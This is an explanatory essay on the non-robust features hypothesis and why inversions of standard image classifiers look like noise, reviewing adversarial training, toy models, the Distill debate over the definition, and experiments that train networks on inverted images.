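# The non-robust features hypothesis as an explanation of noise-like inversions of standard image classifiers

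## Inverting a classifier, and what the result looks like

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "crab". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose settings, called weights, come from training on many labeled pictures. To find out what information a trained network retains about a photograph, researchers can record the network's internal activations for it and then search for a second image that produces the same activations. This search is called inversion. With an ordinary classifier, the resulting image usually looks like static or like the unrelated picture from which the search began, even though its activations match the photograph's.

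In 2019 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed an explanation called the non-robust features hypothesis. It holds that ordinary classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the class of an image but that people cannot see. If so, an image could carry the patterns of a crab and look like static, or like a dog.

### Representation, readout and search

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The first, which is nearly all of the network, turns the image x into a list of numbers R(x), called the representation, which are the activations of the second-to-last (penultimate) layer. The second is the last layer, a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class and outputs the class with the largest sum. R(x) must therefore contain whatever the network uses to tell a dog from a crab, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

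In ResNet-50, the network used in most of the experiments below, R(x) has 2,048 entries, while a color image of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, has about 150,000. A map from so many numbers to so few has to send many different images to nearly the same point.

Inversion takes a target image x and a starting image x₀, which may be another photograph or random noise. It looks for a change δ to the starting image that solves

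minimize over δ: ‖R(x₀ + δ) − R(x)‖₂

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The method is gradient descent on the pixels. Calculus gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a slight change would bring the two representations closer. The program takes a small step in that direction for all pixels at once, recomputes, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Nothing in the objective rewards x₀ + δ for looking like x, or for looking like a photograph at all.

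Attempts to invert neural networks go back to the 1980s. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to modern image classifiers. They started from random noise and added an image prior to the objective, a penalty that favors smooth pictures with moderate pixel values. With the prior turned far down, the search still matched the activations very accurately, but the result had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to turn representations back into pictures.

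Activation maximization is a close relative of inversion. It drops the target image, picks one coordinate i of the representation (or one class score), and looks for the change that makes it as large as possible:

maximize over δ: R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ

The resulting picture is meant to show whatever the coordinate responds to, such as fur or stripes. Inversion is finished once the two representations match, but maximization has no such end point, so the program keeps changing the image for as long as it runs.

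### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, could make a classifier give a wrong answer. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. Gradient descent on the pixels finds the perturbation δ, much as in an inversion, but the objective concerns the class scores and the length of δ cannot exceed ε.

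The two techniques are similar enough to combine. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues altered photographs in ways a viewer would not notice, so that the network's internal activations for each one resembled those for a different photograph. They then inverted these activations. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the resulting images resembled the second photograph rather than the one that had been altered.

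Adversarial training is the usual defense, and Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still describe it as the most effective one in practice. Standard training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, a measure of how wrong the answers are, small on average over the training images x and their labels y. Adversarial training does the same for the worst loss that an adversary can cause within the limit:

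minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training first runs a short gradient search for a perturbation that raises the loss on the current images, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. Below, a standard classifier is one trained without this search, and a robust classifier is one trained with it.

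### The same search on two classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest comparison of the two. Its six authors are the same six who proposed the non-robust features hypothesis. The paper compares standard and robust ResNet-50 networks on two collections of photographs, ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of those classes into nine broad ones (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect). Robust training is much easier on Restricted ImageNet.

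For the robust networks, the adversary's limit was ε = 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, alters each value by less than one percent of the brightness range, or about two steps on the usual 256-step scale. The robust networks lost some accuracy on unaltered photographs but were much more accurate under attack.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack (ε = 3) |
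|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |

To invert these networks, Engstrom and colleagues used some randomly chosen test photographs as targets and others as starting images. Each search ran for 10,000 steps. They limited the length of δ to 1,000, but this did not constrain the search, because two images of this size with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most about 390 apart.

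With the robust classifier, the search produced an image that showed the target's subject, recognizably if not exactly, whichever photograph it started from. With the standard classifier, the result mostly looked like the starting photograph, and a viewer would have thought it unchanged. But its representation was nearly identical to the target's. The last layer uses only the representation, so the two images were effectively the same for classification. The results on full ImageNet were nearly the same as on the nine-class version.

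Engstrom and colleagues then replaced the starting photograph with Gaussian noise (random pixel values drawn from a bell curve). The robust classifier again yielded pictures of the target's subject, but the standard classifier yielded nothing a viewer could connect with the target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the hypothesis, reports the same contrast on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Inversions of a standard classifier tended to resemble the starting photograph, and those that started from noise did not resemble the target, even with ten times as many search steps.

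Another experiment by Engstrom and colleagues bears most directly on why this happens. They ran the search with larger and larger caps on the length of δ and recorded how close the representation came to the target's, as a fraction of the length of the target's representation. With the standard classifier, the search could consistently get close to the target's representation while staying near the starting photograph. With the robust classifier, it could get close only when the cap was far larger than the ε = 3 used in training.

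Searching a little further than distance 3 from the training images did not defeat adversarial training, which is somewhat surprising because the training puts pressure on the network only within that distance. When a tight cap kept the match poor, the unfinished result still showed some recognizable features of the target. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that for a robust classifier, images may have to look alike to have similar representations.

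The evidence is stronger for standard classifiers than for robust ones. With standard classifiers, the search finds a nearby image that has the target's representation, which shows that such images exist. It finds none with robust classifiers, but gradient descent may have missed one, so that finding depends on how reliable the search is. This limitation matters less here because the puzzle concerns standard classifiers.

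Engstrom and colleagues have evidence that inverting a robust classifier recovers more than a generic picture of the class. They inverted photographs from other parts of ImageNet and structured random patterns, none of which belonged to any of the network's nine classes. Starting from noise, the search recovered pictures that resembled these as well. The representation in a robust classifier must therefore hold a good deal of information about an image besides its class. An inversion that resembles the original image shows that visible information is present in R(x), but not that the last layer uses that information to choose the class.

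They also blended the representations of two photographs in varying proportions and inverted the blends. With the robust classifier, one subject changed plausibly into the other. The standard classifier's results looked like one photograph laid transparently over the other, which was the image each search had started from.

For activation maximization, Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps to maximize single coordinates of R(x), starting from photographs and from noise. With the robust classifier, maximizing a given coordinate produced the same visible feature from every starting image, and the test photographs with the highest values of that coordinate also showed the feature. By stopping as soon as the chosen coordinate exceeded all the others, they could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph while leaving the rest of its content in place. They could also increase the standard classifier's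 coordinates, but the resulting pictures meant nothing to a viewer. Many resembled the starting image, and others contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. They also tried VGG16, an older standard network with a reputation for more readable visualizations. Even with random shifts and rotations to help the search, its pictures were much less readable than the robust network's.

All of these are judgments by eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested recognition with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They inverted ten standard networks at several layers for 400 photographs in 16 everyday categories, starting from noise and using no image prior. Participants saw each result for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category. Their accuracy fell from layer to layer and ended near chance, while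 the networks still classified the same images correctly. Poor optimization was not the cause, since the activations of result and target generally had correlations close to 1, and small differences in match quality did not predict which images people could recognize. Inversions of adversarially trained networks were significantly more recognizable, though at the late layers they were still much less recognizable than real photographs.

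Inverting a robust classifier can also fail. Lee and Chung inverted a small robust network, a ResNet-18, and got clear pictures for the training images that such networks reliably learn. But all 60 of their robust ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 training images, and inversions of images from this group degenerated into noise or distorted artifacts. The contrast between standard and robust training nonetheless extends beyond classifiers. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes it for CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Inverting a robust version gave fairly accurate pictures, down to small lettering, whereas a version without robust training needs an image prior before the search finds anything meaningful.

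### Photograph, static and pattern

Inversions of standard classifiers have three appearances with different causes, so calling them all noise would conflate the three.

When the search begins from a photograph, it changes the image too faintly to see, so the result looks like the original photograph rather than noise. For example, if the search starts from a photograph of a beagle and the target is a crab, the result still looks like a beagle.

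When the search begins from noise, the result is that noise plus a faint change. This is the picture most people have in mind. Most of the visible static was in the randomly generated starting image, x₀, and would look much the same if the target had been a frog instead of a crab, so it is a mistake to read it as what the classifier has retained of the crab. This follows from the experiment with the cap. If a small δ is enough to carry the representation to the target, then a viewer sees mostly x₀ and cannot make out δ. To see δ itself, one would have to subtract x₀ from the result and increase the contrast.

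How far this holds depends on the strength of the starting noise. Feather and colleagues began from rather faint noise, with pixel values scattered around mid-gray with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a 224-by-224 image, such noise has a total length of about 19, in the same units as the adversary's limit of 3. A change of length 3 would be invisible against it, but a change of length 20 would supply about half of the visible grain. Their program took 24,000 steps, each of length up to 1 at the beginning, so the search could have added a fair amount of grain. Their pictures are therefore good evidence that people cannot recognize the inversions of standard networks, but weaker evidence that all the static is left over from the starting noise.

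Activation maximization can instead produce visible abstract patterns, typically fine-grained (high-frequency), that were not in the starting image. This is probably because maximization has no target to reach. The program keeps adding to the change until its steps run out, so a pattern that would have been invisible after a few steps grows strong enough to see. If so, these patterns are the closest thing to a direct view of what a standard network responds to, though an exaggerated one.

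We need to explain why an inversion can stop so close to where it began. Very near an ordinary photograph of a beagle is another image that looks the same to us, but that a standard classifier represents almost exactly as it represents a crab. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found a version of this when they weakened their image prior, and they took it to confirm that these networks have "strong non-natural confounders". They also attributed adversarial perturbations to a kind of structured noise that hardly ever occurs in natural images. On that reading, the small change exploits a quirk of the network and has nothing to do with crabs. But the change brought some two thousand numbers close to the values that a real crab produces, and the classifier uses those same numbers to classify real photographs correctly, so we still need to explain what the change contained.

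## The hypothesis and its five steps

Ilyas and colleagues would answer that the change contained real evidence of a crab. In their view, it contained faint patterns that are common to photographs of crabs but absent from photographs of dogs, and the classifier learned these patterns because they help it choose the right label.

Their paper is about adversarial perturbations and uses inversion mostly to build datasets. Using the hypothesis to explain noise-like inversions requires some further assumptions, which are easier to spot once the terms are defined precisely.

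### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1, and extend easily to more. A feature is any function f that takes an image x and returns a number. How furry an image looks could be a feature, and so could the brightness of its top left pixel. For convenience, Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution D, from which both training and test images come.

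A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over images and labels drawn from D. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label. A feature that correlates negatively with the label becomes useful once its sign is reversed.

A useful feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives an adversary:

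E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Δ is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as all those of size at most ε. For each image, the adversary picks the change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the correct label.

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Its average under attack is therefore negative, so small changes can make it point to the wrong class.

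With two classes, the weighted sum in the network's last layer becomes

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

where the features f are the entries of R(x), w_f are their weights and b is a constant. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ]. Raising one weight slightly lowers this loss in proportion to E[ y · f(x) ], the usefulness of that feature. Robustness appears nowhere in the calculation, so training has no reason to prefer fur to an invisible pattern that predicts equally well. Adversarial training counts the worst-case loss instead, so if a classifier has only one feature and that feature is non-robust, any positive weight on it makes the loss worse.

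### The argument

With these terms, the explanation of noise-like inversions has five steps:

1. Image datasets contain patterns that predict the class and that a tiny change to the image can reverse.
2. Standard training produces classifiers that use these patterns.
3. A search without an image prior shows what the representation responds to, including these patterns.
4. To people, the patterns look like noise.
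5. Robust training removes the patterns from the representation, so inversions of a robust classifier are recognizable.

Ilyas and colleagues state steps 1 and 2 outright, and these make up the hypothesis proper. Step 2 does not follow from step 1. In their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same six authors point out that a dataset may contain predictive patterns that only some network designs can learn. They also say that they never meant to attribute every adversarial perturbation to useful features. Overfitting, for example, can also make a classifier fragile, so the static in a given inversion could come from either source.

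Ilyas and colleagues argue that image priors hide features that are predictive for a standard model, and Engstrom and colleagues add that a prior makes it hard to tell what came from the model and what came from the prior. These are good reasons to distrust a search with a prior, but they cover only about half of step 3. The other half, which neither group states, is the assumption that a search without a prior gives a faithful picture. This doesn't follow from their arguments, because a great many images match the target's representation and gradient descent returns just one of them.

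Step 4 has the least support in the original paper. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but their definitions do not mention appearance, and a pattern can be incomprehensible without looking like static. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) do state in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* that such features, because they are brittle, are generally unrecognizable to people and look like noise when isolated in an image.

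There is some direct evidence for this from a simplified setting. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) took features from the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a linear model with fixed features, and sorted them into robust and non-robust ones. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) reports that the useful non-robust features look like random patterns to the human eye. These results don't show whether the same is true of the features of a trained ResNet-50.

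Step 5 combines two claims. The first is that adversarial training keeps a classifier from relying on non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this in networks trained to reproduce their input: every feature the adversary flips adds to the loss, and non-robust features also interfere more with the other features the network stores. The second claim is that the remaining features mean something to people. Engstrom and colleagues argue that people ignore small changes to an image, so a network trained to ignore them too should end up with features more like ours. That is plausible, but a feature could withstand every small change and still mean nothing to a viewer.

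Ilyas and colleagues come closest to the whole argument in their conclusion, where they write that explanations of a model cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as it relies on non-robust features.

### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show how a classifier can become almost perfect by combining patterns too weak to notice. A version with concrete numbers uses gray images of 1,024 pixels (32 by 32) in two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Pixel i has mean 0.1 · s_i · y and standard deviation 1, where each s_i is either +1 or −1 and the signs vary irregularly across the image. Pixels with s_i = +1 are therefore very slightly brighter on average in class +1, and the rest are very slightly brighter on average in class −1.

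A single pixel gives the right class only 54% of the time. But suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel by its sign and takes the average:

R(x) = (1/1,024) · Σ s_i · x_i

The mean of R(x) is 0.1 · y. Averaging 1,024 independent pixels reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/32, so each class mean is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. The sign of R(x) therefore matches y for about 99.9% of images. Tsipras and colleagues give the general rule that, with d pixels, a mean of 3/√d per pixel is enough for more than 99% accuracy.

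To invert this classifier, we start from a typical image of class −1, where R is −0.1, and use a typical image of class +1, where R is +0.1, as the target. R rises fastest when every pixel moves in the direction of its sign s_i, so gradient descent adds the same multiple of s_i to every pixel and stops when it has added 0.2 · s_i. The length of this change is 0.2 × √1,024 = 6.4, whereas two images drawn at random are about 45 apart.

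The search changes each pixel by only a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel noise, so the result looks like the starting image. Subtracting the starting image shows the signs s_i as light and dark specks in no apparent order, even though the search has recovered the true difference between the classes correctly in every pixel.

Under the definitions, R(x) has a usefulness of 0.95 when scaled to variance 1. An adversary needs a change of length 3.2 to reduce this usefulness to zero, and a change of length 6.4 to reverse it to −0.95.

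Next, suppose the pixels are pure noise, with no real difference between the classes, and someone trains a classifier on 64 labeled images. By chance, each pixel will be slightly brighter in one class of these images than in the other. Let t_i be the signs of these chance differences. With 64 images, the chance means average about 0.1 per pixel in size, the same as the real means before. The signed average with t_i in place of s_i therefore classifies about 99.9% of the training images correctly, but does no better than guessing on new ones.

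| | Signs s_i (real difference) | Signs t_i (fitted to chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on training images | about 99.9% | about 99.9% |
| Correct on new images | about 99.9% | 50% |
| Change made by the inversion | 0.2 per pixel, length 6.4 | 0.2 per pixel, length 6.4 |
| Appearance of the change | irregular specks | irregular specks |

An inversion containing a predictive pattern and one containing a chance pattern would look the same to a viewer. A noise-like inversion therefore shows that a classifier is sensitive to a pattern, but finding out whether the pattern predicts the class takes separate evidence. Engstrom and colleagues draw the same distinction in their answers to critics, under the heading "sensitivity vs reliance". They note that if perturbations exploited only chance patterns, a new classifier trained on the perturbed images would fail on real images. Their experiments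 with relabeled datasets test this.

High accuracy on new images does not settle the question either. It rules out a classifier that uses only t_i, but a classifier's accuracy could come from some patterns and its sensitivity from others.

The example also shows why step 4 needs its own evidence. Suppose s_i is +1 in the left half of the image and −1 in the right half. The feature's accuracy and the length of the change that reverses it stay the same. But the inversion now adds a light half and a dark half, which anyone could describe after subtracting the starting image. A non-robust feature looks like static only if its pattern is irregular, and the definitions do not require that.

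Step 5 requires another feature that the classifier can use. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, this is one extra pixel, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. An adversary that may change every pixel by up to 0.2 can reverse all the weak pixels but barely affects the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images has at most 19% under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel gets 95% in both cases, and its inversion changes only that pixel, from −1 to +1, which produces a spot with twice the amplitude of the pixel noise.

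A different adversary can make the strong pixel non-robust and the weak pattern robust. If the total length of the change is limited to 2, the adversary can flip the strong pixel but cannot reverse the weak pattern, which takes a change of length more than 3.2. So whether a feature is robust depends on Δ, which the researcher chooses. Robust features will tend to be visible to people only if Δ closely matches the changes that people ignore.

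Tsipras and colleagues found a similar division on real images, using linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust classifier gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they supplied only the strongly correlated pixels. They add that when training data are limited, brittle features can arise from noise, as the signs t_i do.

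### When the class difference is visible but the search goes elsewhere

In the pixel example, the inversion looks like static because the difference between the classes is static. Ilyas and colleagues analyze a model in which a search could go in the wrong direction even if that difference were easy to recognize. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the images x in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y · μ and covariance Σ. The vector μ points from one class average to the other, and Σ describes how much the images within a class vary in each direction.

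The best classifier for this problem is

C(x) = sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

The classifier's score changes fastest along its gradient, which is Σ⁻¹μ rather than μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the component of μ along each principal direction by the variance in that direction. This makes sense for classification because where images of the same class hardly vary, even a slight difference between the class averages helps tell the classes apart.

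Suppose there are just two directions, with variances 1 and 0.01, and μ is (1, 0.1). The class averages differ ten times as much in the first direction as in the second. But the gradient is (1, 10), so a search that follows it moves almost entirely in the second direction, at an angle of 79 degrees to the line between the averages. This happens even though no other classifier is more accurate. If the first direction were something visible, such as the outline of a claw, and the second a faint texture, the search would add mostly texture.

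This also explains why the classifier is fragile. It in effect measures distance relative to the spread of the data, while the adversary is limited by plain pixel distance. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the adversary does the least damage when the images vary equally in all directions, which is when the two measures of distance agree.

Adversarial training leaves the learned μ unchanged but replaces the covariance with

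Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the adversary's limit grows. The term (1/λ)·I adds the same amount to every variance, which makes the most difference to the smallest ones, so the classifier now treats the narrow direction as less reliable than it is. In the example, an adversary whose changes have a typical length of 0.06 gives λ = 100. The learned variances become about 1.02 and 0.026, and the angle falls from 79 to 70 degrees.

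In general, the cosine of the angle between μ and the gradient can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ) for the worst possible μ, where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Robust training reduces κ, so the gradient aligns better with μ in the worst case. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as an explanation for what Tsipras and colleagues had seen in real networks, where the gradients of standard classifiers look very noisy and those of robust ones follow edges and other visible parts of the image.

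The theorem is limited to small attacks and a slightly simplified adversary, and with more than two dimensions it does not guarantee a better angle for every μ. Robust training also cannot produce a recognizable inversion if μ itself is meaningless. In the pixel example without the strong pixel, every direction has the same variance, so the gradient already points along μ. Robust training leaves that direction unchanged, and the inversion would still look like static. Recognizable inversions therefore require classes that differ visibly, as photographs of crabs and dogs do.

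### Disputes over the definition

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with the authors' replies. The introduction, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that the commenters replicated many of the experiments, with no failed replications. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, nonetheless criticized the definition of a non-robust feature.

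Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looks at linear features, f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ, where a is a list of pixel weights and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx. For these, robust usefulness splits into two parts:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / ‖a‖_Σ

The split works because a change δ shifts a linear feature by the same amount whatever the image. The adversary therefore always does best by pushing along a, toward the wrong class, and this always reduces usefulness by the same amount. The first term is the ordinary usefulness. The ratio in the second term measures non-robustness and is large when the data vary little in the direction a. For the pixel example, the formula gives 0.95 − 0.30ε, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 3.2, as before.

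Goh then plotted the usefulness and robustness of features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. His features were the main directions in which the photographs vary. The fine-grained directions were less robust but also less useful. None stood out as both useful and non-robust, so he found two ways to construct such features.

One is an ensemble. Goh took all the directions below a certain level of robustness, gave each the sign of its correlation with the label, and added them up. This repeats the pixel example with real photographs, and he considers it the closest to what the authors had in mind.

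The other is contamination, in which he mixed a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. Suppose a feature for fur has a usefulness of 0.9 and a non-robustness of 0.1, and an unrelated pattern has a usefulness of 0 and a non-robustness of 10. Mix them in equal parts and rescale to variance 1. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.64 and a non-robustness of about 7, so an adversarial change of length 0.5 brings its average down to about −2.9. The mixture meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though all of its usefulness comes from the fur feature and nearly all of its non-robustness comes from the useless pattern.

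Contamination is a serious problem for this explanation of noise-like inversions. If each entry of the representation R(x) mixed a useful feature with a useless pattern, the classifier could still be accurate on new images, and every entry could meet the definition of a non-robust feature. But an inversion would add mostly the useless pattern, because altering the entries that way takes the smallest change to the image. The resulting static would then contain no information about crabs.

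Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but they argue that their experiments rule it out as the full explanation. When they perturb images toward another class and relabel them by a fixed rule, a contaminated feature changes only in its useless part. The fur stays in the picture and now goes with the wrong label, so a classifier trained on such images should fail on ordinary ones. Instead, it does far better than chance. This is a good answer, but it rests on the experiment, not the definition. Goh says that finding a definition that separates ensembles from contaminated features is an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that such a definition is needed.

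Nakkiran goes further in a note to *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), calling the definition vacuous because it gives every data distribution non-robust features. He says that for every robust feature f, there is a non-robust feature f′ that agrees with f on the data distribution.

To build one, let f′ equal f on every image that the distribution can produce and −f on all other images. Then f′ is as useful as f, since the two never differ on real data. But an adversary can reverse the sign of f′ by moving an image slightly off the distribution. This weakness comes entirely from the values of f′ on images that never occur, so it reflects nothing in the data.

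The reply to Nakkiran addresses his experiments, which produced perturbations that do not carry over to other classifiers, but not this charge. The charge seems correct as a criticism of the formal definition. The definition lets any function count as a feature, so every dataset with a useful feature also contains useful non-robust features. The hypothesis is a real claim only if there is some limit on which functions count, for example to those that networks learn from the data.

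Later papers add limits of this kind. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units of a network's representation layer as features, and Tsilivis and Kempe count only the features of the kernel. Both choices exclude arbitrary constructions like f′, although a unit in the representation layer can still be a contaminated mixture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) treats features as filters on the image and calls one truly useful only if it works under several kinds of training, not just classification. A pattern could fail this much stricter standard and still predict the class well.

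*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) discusses a different weakness, found in definitions that compare only averages. Suppose the class averages of a feature are 2.1ε apart and the adversary can move each image's value by ε. The averages stay in the right order, so the feature counts as robust, but the two classes overlap almost completely and the feature is nearly useless. Under the paper's alternative definition, a feature is non-robust if the adversary can make its distribution in one class close to its distribution in the other.

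Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, keep the original formulas but restrict them to what they call data features, which correlate statistically with the data distribution. As worded, this restriction does not exclude f′, which correlates with the label as well as f does. Their practical test does more to exclude such features. They train more copies of the network from different random starting weights and check whether a perturbation made for one copy also changes the output of the others. It should affect all the copies if it exploits a pattern in the data, but only the one it was made for if it exploits an accident of that copy's weights. They expect most perturbations to fall between these extremes, in which case even a better definition would not sort them neatly into two kinds.

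## Class information in the inversions themselves

The most direct way to test whether an invisible change carries information about the class is to train a new network only on inversions. If the network can then label ordinary photographs, it has presumably learned something that real members of each class share. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include frogs, trucks and ships.

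### Building the two datasets

The procedure replaces each training photograph x, which has the label y, with an inversion:

1. Train a classifier on the original photographs and then leave it fixed.
2. Pick a starting image x₀, which is either a random training photograph or Gaussian noise.
3. Change x₀ by gradient descent until its representation is close to that of x.
4. Save the result with the label y, whatever x₀ showed.
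5. After doing this for every training photograph, train a new network on the saved images in the standard way and test it on unaltered photographs.

Using a robust classifier in step 1 produces the robustified dataset. Using a standard classifier produces the non-robust dataset, which Ilyas and colleagues included as a control. Searches that started from photographs took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, and those that started from noise took 10,000. Even the shorter searches could cover a distance of 100, while two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 apart, so nothing kept the result near x₀.

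The new dataset is supposed to keep every feature that the fixed classifier C uses and to make all other features useless:

average of y · f(x) in the new dataset = average of y · f(x) in the original data, if C uses f

average of y · f(x) in the new dataset = 0, if C does not use f

The search satisfies the first condition, since matching the representation gives each entry nearly the value it had for x. Nobody can enforce the second condition directly, because there is no list of the features that C ignores. Instead, Ilyas and colleagues choose x₀ without regard to y, so that on average its content is unrelated to the label. They then assume that the search changes only the features it optimizes.

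This assumption cannot be literally true, because almost any function of an image changes when the pixels do. The experiment needs only a weaker version, in which the side effects of the search do not depend on the label. Even this weaker version could fail for either dataset. When a search on a robust classifier produces the outline of a frog, it might also produce the fine texture that usually goes with it, which would put non-robust patterns back into the robustified dataset. A search on a standard classifier might add a trace of the frog's shape that is too faint for people to notice but strong enough for a network to learn.

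### What a new network learns from them

Ilyas and colleagues report these results on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, with and without an attack that may change an image by a length of up to ε:

| Training data and method | Accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
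| Non-robust dataset, starting from photographs | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Non-robust dataset, starting from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |
| Robustified dataset, starting from photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified dataset, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

The labels in the non-robust dataset that started from photographs would seem random to a person who studied all 50,000 images. One image labeled "frog" looks like a truck, and the next looks like a ship. Yet a network trained only on this dataset labeled 87.68% of real photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

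This is strong evidence for step 1 of the argument, that image datasets contain predictive but fragile patterns. It also means the search cannot have added only the useless part of Goh's contaminated features, or only patterns the first classifier had picked up by chance, since neither would have helped with real photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues considered whether the images encode the first classifier's weights, which a second network of the same design could recover. They therefore trained networks of other designs on both datasets and got the same results. This makes a literal copy of the weights unlikely, since weights for one design don't work in another. The results do not exclude looser copying, and they acknowledge that the experiment resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

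The possible trace of visible shape is harder to dismiss. Accuracy of 0.82% under attack is weak evidence against it, because a standard network trained on the original photographs, with every visible feature available, reaches only 4.49%. Limiting how far the search can move each image is a better safeguard. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Ang Li and three co-authors, describes a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 in which no image moved more than 0.5 from its starting photograph. Spread evenly, that is less than one percent of the brightness range per pixel value. Networks trained on these images with labels still did well on real photographs, so a strong hidden copy of the target is not necessary for that result.

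Researchers can also use the datasets to measure what networks learn from ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) built both kinds of dataset for CIFAR-10 and two collections of digits, MNIST and SVHN, and used them to track what a network learns during training. On all three, standard training mainly taught the network non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones. This supports step 2, that standard classifiers use such patterns, though "non-robust" here means whatever an inversion of a standard classifier contains.

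### Static as training data

The 45.60% result matters most for noise-like inversions because the training images in that experiment look like static. With 10,000 test photographs, luck would move a guessing network's accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the network clearly learned something about real photographs from the static. But its lead over guessing was only about 42% of the standard network's, compared with about 91% for the network trained on inversions that started from photographs.

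Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from a distribution shift, a difference in kind between the training and test images. Training only on images that look like static does not require a network to detect a faint pattern among outlines, shadows and backgrounds. The robustified dataset fits this explanation. Its noise-started images resemble the original photographs, and starting from noise instead of photographs lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points.

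There is also independent evidence that classifiers relying on non-robust patterns lose accuracy when image conditions change. Mouton and colleagues tested medical image classifiers on pictures with blur, random noise, altered contrast and similar defects. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, a standard network's accuracy (averaged over classes) fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while an adversarially trained one fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. Networks trained only on non-robust features generally lost about as much accuracy as the standard ones. However, none of these networks had to generalize from static to photographs, so the comparison only makes the explanation more plausible.

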